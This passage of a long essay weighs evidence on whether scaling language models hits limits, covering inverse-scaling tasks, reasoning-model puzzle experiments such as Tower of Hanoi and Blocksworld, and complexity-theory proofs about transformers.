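A score that falls as models grow would be better evidence for a limit than a list of errors. In 2022 a group of researchers offered up to $100,000 for tasks that produce such scores, in a contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). They tested the entries on models spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute, including some that entrants could not access, so that nobody could tailor a task to one company's models. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each, and none met the standard for a second prize or the grand prize.

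The winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model has to copy a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, and larger models tend to correct it. In another, the model has to give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines π as 462. In a third, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, after several examples in which good bets happened to win and bad ones to lose. In the final case, a good bet loses or a bad one wins, and larger models more often judge the bet by its result.

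McKenzie and colleagues gave the most specific reason in this debate for expecting greater size not to help. They thought larger models fail at such tasks because they are better at predicting text. On their account, larger models have learned more firmly how a sentence usually goes, imitate common errors of logic more faithfully, and pick up misleading patterns in the examples. If so, the fault is in what training rewards, and more of the same training could make the failures worse.

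Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google then tried the tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they reported that scores still fell steadily with model size on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, scores fell and then rose, and on the remaining one, larger PaLM models did better. The researchers suggested that each task contains an easier, misleading task, such as repeating a familiar phrase, and that small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the misleading task, and large models do the intended one. They called this explanation speculative and did not test it.

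Adding one solved example to the prompt made the curves for the four remaining tasks flat or U-shaped as well. But a score that has turned upwards may still be poor. On several tasks the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest, and on the one with negated questions the best score was close to guessing. GPT-4 also corrected a spelling mistake that it had been told to copy. A fivefold increase in compute reversed trends that had held over much larger ranges, so it is risky to extend a curve in either direction.

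Researchers are still finding tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared models of different sizes within four families that handle both images and text. On 13 kinds of question, including jigsaws, locating objects and reasoning about several views of one scene, a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of the families. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined 1,485 problems from five well-known benchmarks and found that larger models did worse on 115 of them, or about 8%. The average effect on those problems was very large, but that figure is hard to interpret because the problems were selected for showing the effect. Overall, larger models do worse on some problems within these tests, but not on most of them.

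More inference compute can also lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probability or irrelevant code inserted between the facts and the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less.

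The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 each question five times and ranked the answers by length, so the longer answers may have come from attempts that were already going wrong. When they set the length of the reasoning themselves, R1's decline in accuracy disappeared, while Claude's remained. They had also designed the questions to produce this failure. On standard sets of arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high as the reasoning lengthened, and most of the old prize-winning tasks showed little decline. So the experiment shows that longer reasoning is not always better, but not that reasoning models have reached a limit.

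### What changed between real generations

Comparisons between commercial models rarely isolate the effect of size. Patel's *Will scaling work?* (December 2023) presents the case for and against scaling as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic points out that Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated five times as much compute as GPT-4 but scored about the same on standard tests. The believer replies that Google had probably not caught up with OpenAI's methods. Either could be right, because the two companies' models differed in far more than size.

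GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, comes closer to a test of size. Epoch AI estimates that it used three to ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, and it was not a reasoning model. Kaplan's law predicts that such an increase lowers the loss by only 5% to 11%. At launch, OpenAI published figures comparing it with GPT-4o, the company's usual chat model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

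| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| School mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three, so larger pretraining apparently still helped. But the small reasoning model did far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and far worse at recalling facts. That makes sense if facts take up room in the network, while a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem by writing more steps. OpenAI had also improved its data and post-training by the time it built GPT-4.5, so these figures may overstate the effect of size.

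GPT-4.5's gains were substantial, which counts against the common reading of the model as proof that scaling had failed. Reasoning training offered a way to improve models with less compute, and OpenAI then used less compute for GPT-5.

The o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, shows how much factors other than size can contribute. The sceptic in Patel's dialogue had said that nobody had shown a way to increase a model's underlying abilities with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that turn out well. Within a year, o1 and then o3 were solving problems that large increases in pretraining had not solved, including problems in ARC-AGI-1. One can still argue that reinforcement learning only drew out abilities the network already had, but this hardly matters for a claim about what language models cannot do, because users get the right answer either way.

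The table below collects comparisons in which the researchers changed one main thing.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size, by about ten times the compute | PaLM's design and method | Word in Context rises above chance |
| Balance of parameters and text | Training compute (Gopher and Chinchilla) | Over 7 points more on MMLU |
| Wording of the prompt | GPT-3 | Sorting five numbers rises from 28% to 76% |
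| Inference compute, by 172 times | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 rises from 75.7% to 87.5% |
| Two memory settings in the harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public ARC-AGI-3 games rise from 13.3% to 38.3% |

These results cannot sensibly be combined into a percentage for each ingredient, because the tests differ and the ingredients depend on each other. Wei and colleagues report that asking LaMDA models for a chain of thought on mathematical word problems brought no benefit until the models had about 68 billion parameters. In a related experiment, training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at about 68 billion. Another group soon got the benefit from smaller models of a different design, so the threshold is not fixed. But among LaMDA models, the benefit of either technique depended heavily on model size.

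Patel's believer explains why reinforcement learning probably works the same way. A program can reward a model for a correct proof only if the model occasionally produces one. Once the model succeeds on one attempt in a hundred, training can raise that to ten and then ninety. On this account, pretraining, including its size, made models good enough for the later methods to work, and those methods then produced gains that size alone would have produced much more slowly, if at all.

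Gains from better data can also be mistaken for the effect of size. A model trained on ordinary web pages learns a lot about gossip and advertising before it learns any serious mathematics, because predicting the common kinds of text lowers its loss fastest. A smaller model can learn the same skills as a larger one if developers train it on more proofs and well-written programs. This is one reason recent small models outperform much larger ones from 2020.

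The public evidence on larger pretraining in 2026 is indirect. Anthropic apparently improved most of its Claude models that year without exceeding the biggest training runs of 2025. The developers of the best systems do not publish smaller models trained in exactly the same way, or the loss curves that would show how much the last tenfold increase in scale helped. Size was probably responsible for much of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while reasoning training and inference compute have probably contributed more than size to progress in mathematics, programming and puzzles since late 2024. The case for size is still strongest for factual knowledge.

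### Arguments about the next increase

Gwern argued that small reductions in loss can reflect large gains in ability. Early in training, a model's loss falls a lot as it learns how words are spelled. Later reductions are tiny but require more understanding. He compares "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things" with the same sentence using "she". Any reader would notice the mistake, but always choosing the right pronoun instead of guessing would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. People predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and he estimated that the models of 2020 were more than 0.4 bits worse. He argued that this gap contains everything the models still get wrong, from who is alive in a story to what happens to ice cream in a freezer.

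The argument shows that a perfect predictor would have to understand a great deal, but not how much compute that would take. Gwern acknowledged this gap when he said the reasoning had seemed suspiciously like "a magic trick" until GPT-3 worked. He said he didn't know what still larger models would learn, and knew of nobody who did.

He also overstated GPT-3's improvement, writing that it had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first number appears to use logarithms to base 2, and the second natural logarithms. In natural-log units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to 25%, near the 22% that Kaplan's law predicts for 160 times the compute. Scaling had therefore reduced loss less than he thought, but GPT-3's striking new abilities had also come from a smaller reduction, which makes the next reduction look more promising.

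nost accepted most of the enthusiasts' case: that loss would keep falling, that it might fall all the way to the floor, and that a model which reached the floor would have a large share of all human abilities. The objection was to the step after that. Nobody had shown that models get smarter fast enough for an affordable increase in compute to matter. The evidence for it was a single jump, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and even that was doubtful. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 had done about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that developers had trained on examples of each task. Perhaps the larger model had mostly become easier to prompt.

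This reasoning is sound, and it still applies to anyone who infers the next jump from the last one, but the forecast that came with it has done badly. In 2021 nost expected larger models to be useful but "banal", not smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and thought that little would come of their abstract reasoning. GPT-4 was then a second jump, and the systems of 2026 prove theorems. These results count against the forecast because nost predicted what would happen as well as calling the evidence thin, although one could argue that the forecast was about size alone and that reasoning training came from elsewhere.

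Another of nost's predictions has held up better. GPT-3 once wrote a summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore is killed and later turns up in the hospital wing. nost predicted that GPT-4 would make this kind of mistake less often, but that when larger models did fail, their mistakes would be just as absurd. The p^k formula also suggests that larger models will go longer without a mistake but that the mistakes will be just as bad. This fits Marcus's experience of needing an hour to find the kind of failure he once found within a few lines. However, nost added a note a few months later saying that the post no longer fully reflected their views, and that early BIG-Bench results did show some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

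In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. The weak version is that loss falls with compute along a power law. Training a bigger model can test this, but they consider it uninteresting unless lower loss brings new abilities. The strong version is that lower loss does bring new abilities. They argue that nobody can refute this, because its supporters never say which ability will appear or when, and can respond to any failure by saying the model needs ten times more scale.

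This is a fair criticism of how people usually state the hypothesis, and it explains why "just wait for the next model" is hard to argue with. But supporters have sometimes been more specific. Gwern wrote in 2020 that, judging by eye from the graphs, benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a descendant of the Winograd Schema Challenge, would be solved by the time models had 10 trillion parameters. Critics also make specific predictions possible when they name a task that a left-to-right model supposedly can't do, as OpenAI did with Word in Context. A supporter of scaling can then predict that a model ten times larger will do it, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register such predictions before they train the model. If the method were fixed and the amount of compute stated, ordinary experiments could test the strong version of the hypothesis.

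The newest argument is about the symbolic models that GPT-6 Astra built while playing ARC Prize's games. Marcus took them as vindication of nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic methods. In one game, Astra used a compact code in its notes to record the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms. It also listed what each control did.

Marcus has a case, because he had long said that good reasoning needs representations of this kind, while many of his opponents had treated symbols as a dead end. Astra, with a harness that carries its notes from one move to the next, also comes close to the symbolic memory that he said in 2022 would count as a paradigm shift.

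The notes don't support the claim that someone has to build the symbols in. If Astra learned in training to keep such notes, the method Marcus criticised produced what he said it lacked. If OpenAI added a separate symbolic component, he was right about the engineering too. Marcus called his reaction very tentative. Nobody outside the company can say how much of Astra's success comes from its size, so that success neither confirms nor refutes the scaling hypothesis.

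Counting any use of symbols as vindication would be too easy, because every chain of thought consists of symbols, including GPT-3's about the dead cow. Astra's notes are more interesting only if they are accurate and the model relies on them. Marcus considers the robustness of this ability the key question. Researchers could test it by changing a rule halfway through a game to see whether Astra corrects its notes, or by secretly altering one line of the notes to see whether its next moves go wrong in the way the altered line implies.

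## Puzzle experiments that vary wording or difficulty

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a rule by keeping the rule fixed and changing the wording or difficulty of the task. For example, they might rename the people in a word problem or add digits to a multiplication. A short program can generate thousands of new versions, which greatly reduces the risk that the test problems appeared in the model's training data, and another program can usually check the answers.

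Someone who understands a word problem can solve it whatever the people in it are called, so a model that does worse when the names change was probably relying on its memory of similar questions. A drop in accuracy on longer tasks is harder to interpret. The model may lack the rule, or it may have it but apply it slightly unreliably. Even a careful person who knows how to multiply makes more mistakes with eight-digit numbers than with three-digit ones, because there are more steps. Much of the argument over the best-known experiments is about which explanation is correct.

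### Long multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, asked OpenAI's models to multiply whole numbers of up to five digits. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to almost nothing on larger numbers. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, none larger than three digits by three digits or four digits by two digits. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes but still failed on larger ones. The same pattern appeared after training on worked solutions and after a $50,000 run that continued long after the scores had levelled off.

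The researchers concluded that the models were matching parts of each problem to similar calculations in their training data. They also found shortcuts the models could use. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get the ends of an answer right without doing the multiplication. They argued that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks, because a model writes one token after another and an early mistake makes what follows wrong. They did not think telling a model to work step by step would solve this.

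The study had good evidence about GPT-3, but its conclusion covered transformers in general. It included no reasoning models, which can detect a mistake and backtrack.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, repeated the test on three reasoning models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models multiplied 7,869 by numbers of increasing length. Accuracy started high and fell as the numbers grew, so the limit had moved but was still there. The researchers then told Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, with every digit labelled by its place. With this prompt, Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary one. The improvement is easier to explain if the model sometimes loses track of which digit it needs than if it can't combine steps at all.

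### Blocksworld in disguise

In Blocksworld, a standard problem in automated planning, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group used it to argue that language models cannot plan. Their PlanBench tests include 600 problems with three to five blocks, along with a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same rules but replaces the usual names with unrelated words.

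Until OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, models solved at most a few percent of the disguised problems. The group's *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report that it scored 37.3% on a version with randomised names and that its accuracy fell quickly as plans got longer. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, whereas o1-preview needed more than a minute.

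o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary problems at their original size, but its score fell by almost half when the wording was disguised. A program that applies only the formal rules would score the same on both versions. People would probably do worse on the disguised version too, since familiar words make a problem easier to keep in mind. The drop therefore shows that the model used the meanings of the words, but not that it relied on them alone.

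Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and did not let the models use tools. In the disguised version, they replaced every name with a random string. A separate program checked each plan.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Loss |
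|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Among the models in the table that solved any tasks, the better planners generally lost a smaller share of their solved tasks when random strings replaced the ordinary names. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, since it solved only 161 tasks with ordinary names but its total fell by just 12% with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss may partly reflect prior knowledge of the domains. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, so it could draw on anything it had learned about them. But in the four domains it never recognised, it still lost only 7 of the 141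 tasks it had solved with ordinary names. Conventional planners still use far less computing power, and they did much better in some domains, such as planning routes for planetary rovers. The tasks also accepted any valid plan, which is easier to find than the shortest one.

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) retested language models on PlanBench's own disguised problems. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0%, which is enough to refute the claim that language models can't solve these problems. GPT-5.4 scored only 33.3%, but that may understate its ability. GPT-5-mini marked each plan by comparing it with a reference answer, and could have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference. GPT-5.4 also averaged only 28% over four PlanBench tasks on which the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, which suggests that the settings or the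 marking lowered its scores.

### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse, one of the failures on Krishnan's list, takes its name from *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023). The researchers used GPT-4 to invent celebrities who could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data, then trained models further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they prompted the models with the description, the correct name was no more probable than random words, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

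This is a failure to retrieve facts stored in a model's parameters. When the prompt included the sentence about Barrington, even models from 2023 could name the director. So the experiment doesn't show that models fail to grasp that "A is B" implies "B is A".

The likely cause is the training objective, which lets a network learn to predict the film from the name without learning to predict the name from the film. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that more text won't remove the problem, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. If they are right, making models larger should not help by itself either.

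The same researchers trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better at recalling facts in reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also links the failure to the training objective. On one reversal task, Meta's Llama scored 0%, while GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. The limit therefore comes from one way of training neural networks on text, not from such networks in general.

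These results come from 2023 and 2024, so they do not show how the leading models of 2026 would do. Asking those models about real people would be a poor test. The facts about Tereshkova appear in both orders all over the internet, and a reasoning model could list several women astronauts and check which flew first. A proper retest would train the model on new invented facts, stated in one order only.

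### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, tested whether models had memorised GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They made some versions harder by adding clauses, such as a second price change in a question about a phone call. Other versions included a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

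In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and the small open model Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
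|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this, since Gemma lost eight points but GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point and o1-mini gained slightly. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues also objected to the statistics. They treated each answer as a chance event, like the toss of a weighted coin, and found that the drops were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh's group accepted that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions but rejected the assumptions. They argued that anyone who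 truly understands a question should answer every version of it correctly, so any variation needs explaining. They applied this demanding standard to an imagined schoolchild and did not test real ones.

The irrelevant remarks are better evidence, because they lowered even o1-preview's score by 15 points. Showing models eight worked versions of the same question, without the remark, did not solve the problem. Some of the remarks are arguably unfair, though the one in the kiwi question is not. Another question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a sensible pupil might think that the donation matters.

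The scores stop at o1-preview, so they can't show whether a current model would still subtract the small kiwis. Related tests suggest that 2025 models still had this weakness to some degree. Gema and colleagues lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 by adding irrelevant statements to simple counting questions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes 149 puzzles designed to test whether models are misled by a puzzle's familiar look. Reasoning helped a great deal. The best models, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 59.7% and 58.4% right, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o.

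### Towers and river crossings

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the most widely discussed of these experiments, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could adjust. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

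On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

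One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. If every move has the same chance of being right and one mistake ruins the attempt, the p^k formula gives these rates of success:

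| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will therefore fail on ten discs about two times in three. A small, steady error rate may also explain why Shojaee and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 collapse at nine discs. R1 solved eight discs in 18.2% of attempts, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate, it would solve nine discs about 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts.

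In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) raised two further objections. The first was that output limits ruled out full answers to the larger puzzles. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for twelve discs but not thirteen. Some models also cut their answers short on purpose, writing that the pattern continued. But Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before nine discs, well within the limit, and suggested that they stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had.

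Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models usually made an illegal move long before the end. With eight discs, the first mistake came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. This is a good answer because a model that ran out of room to write would stop after a series of correct moves. The group still removed puzzles with more than twelve discs from the revised paper.

Lawsen's other objection, that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, invalidated some of the results. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The original experiment included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. The revised version covers only up to five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues point out that most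 models had already failed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it even though it almost always completed the 31 moves of the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which shows that length alone doesn't determine difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few river-crossing puzzles of this size.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen discs, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are common in training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compare it to using software in an exam on integration by hand. They are right if the claim is about what a model can execute unaided, though someone who wants the puzzle solved would prefer the program.

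### Slips or a failure to reason

The Apple group also tested whether the collapse came from models picking tokens partly at random. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, and it still failed, at eight discs instead of nine, so random choice was not the main cause. A mistake can also arise earlier, while the network computes the probabilities.

Raju and Netrapalli locate the problem there. They found that p^k does not fit the data well, because errors on different tokens are related. In their account, the network gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, the resulting noise accumulates, and the model writes a wrong token when the noise crosses a threshold. For a task of length *c*, they predict an accuracy of

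a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where *r* is a rate of noise, *q* is roughly the number of directions in which an error can go, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete form. When *q* is 2, this reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Suppose a model succeeds on 63% of 100-move tasks. This formula then gives 98% at 50 moves and 22% at 200, while p^k gives 80% and 40%. Accumulating noise can therefore look like a sudden collapse even if nothing about the model's method changes.

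To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disc labels, told the models exactly how to find each move, and asked for the first *c* moves with ten discs. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and the formula fitted the curve well. The experiment strongly suggests that models can fail even when they don't have to work out the method themselves, as Shojaee and colleagues had also found. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a different assumption about how noise grows fitted the data about equally well, and the formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on addition at all until the prompt prescribed a method.

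The two groups disagree mainly about how to describe the results. The Apple researchers count reliable execution as part of reasoning, so a model that knows the procedure but keeps making mistakes in carrying it out has a reasoning limit. Raju and Netrapalli describe the failures as an accumulation of small errors. Their description is more useful for forecasting, because developers can reduce an error rate, and a small reduction can greatly increase the length of the task a model can handle.

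### Later attempts at the same puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still struggled at around eight discs, so answer length did not fully explain the failures. It easily solved the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which earlier models had failed, and even with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work.

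Results from 2026 also vary by model. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable on river crossing as the puzzles got harder, while other models often collapsed. Models can now also produce long correct sequences. In the planning experiment by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for running a lift, which is more steps than the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi requires, though this was its longest plan and not a typical one.

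With help from a harness, models have gone much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the million or so moves for twenty discs. Each call to a model handled a single step. The system discarded suspicious-looking answers and kept asking until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. A lead of three votes would then give about a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake, and a lead of four would raise it to 99%. The result shows that a modest error rate per step need not limit what people can do with models, though it doesn't show that a model could manage the whole task alone, because the system's builders divided the task into steps.

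### Which limits moved

These experiments can vary a task gradually, so they can show where a model starts to fail, and later researchers can check whether that point has moved. The table sorts the results accordingly.

| Claimed limit | Newest models tested | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying long numbers | Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-R1 | Moved to longer numbers |
| Blocksworld with up to five blocks | o1-preview | Almost gone; moved to much larger problems |
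| The same problems in disguise | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 | Almost gone for Gemini; unclear for GPT-5.4 |
| Recalling trained facts in reverse | Models of 2023–24 | Stayed under ordinary training; open for 2026 models |
| School problems with new names and numbers | o1-preview | Small or absent in the best models from the start |
| School problems with irrelevant remarks | o1-preview | Stayed in 2024; open for 2026 models |
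| Tower of Hanoi without tools | Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-R1 | Stayed at about eight discs in 2025; open for 2026 models |
| Small river-crossing puzzles | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Gone for the best models, not for others |

The puzzle size at which models fail will probably grow as accuracy per step improves. The effect of changing only a puzzle's wording is a better candidate for a lasting limit, since a more reliable model could in principle depend just as much on familiar words. In planning, however, that effect shrank from 41% for DeepSeek-R1 to 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers could easily make the same comparison for irrelevant remarks by filling the kiwi templates with new numbers and giving a group of schoolchildren the same test.

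## Mathematical proofs of what language models cannot do

Researchers have proved several theorems about the limits of transformers, or of language models in general. A larger model may solve a puzzle that a smaller one couldn't, but it can't overturn a theorem, so critics often treat these theorems as the best evidence that a limit will last. However, a theorem covers only systems that meet its assumptions, and engineers can get around it by building one that doesn't.

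### Five balls and a long list of swaps

Suppose five numbered balls stand in a row and a text lists a series of swaps: balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and so on. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses finding where ball 5 ends up as its main example. A person would update the row after each swap, so a list twice as long would take twice as many steps.

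A transformer that has to answer immediately can't work this way. It has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 32 or 80, and each layer processes all the input tokens at the same time before passing its results to the next. A longer list gives every layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the number of steps that can build on earlier steps is the same for ten swaps as for ten thousand.

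Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, but the longest chain of gates from input to output must stay the same length as the input grows.

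The proof assumes that the number of bits used to store each number inside the network grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. Real models meet this condition because they use a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than anyone could use in practice.

The problem of tracking the five balls through their swaps is as hard as any in a class called NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper as the input gets longer, but only logarithmically. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed transformer can answer the question in one pass for lists of every length. But Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve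 in polynomial time, a class that appears much larger.

Tracking four objects is easier than tracking five because rearrangements of four have a simpler algebraic structure, which TC⁰ circuits can exploit. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains this for all groups with that kind of structure. With five or more objects, every other task in the same family can be converted into tracking the objects, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). Merrill and colleagues showed that following a chess game is equally hard if the text gives only the start and end square of each move. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) points out that tracking objects resembles interpreting phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann", in which each relation leads from one person to another.

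Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any network as parallel as a transformer would have similar limits. Parallel processing makes large-scale training affordable, so they saw a possible "inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm". The 2024 study supports them by showing that several state-space models, a newer type of network that some researchers had expected to track changes better, are also in TC⁰. A traditional recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a memory, can solve the problem with a single layer. So the limit comes from parallel processing and doesn't apply to all neural networks.

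### More layers or more writing

The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, and a fixed network may still handle every list that anyone would give it. Swaps can be combined in pairs, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. A layer can combine many pairs at once, so a thousand swaps shrink to one rearrangement in ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer needs at most 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers to follow *n* swaps. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it does not round the logarithm up.)

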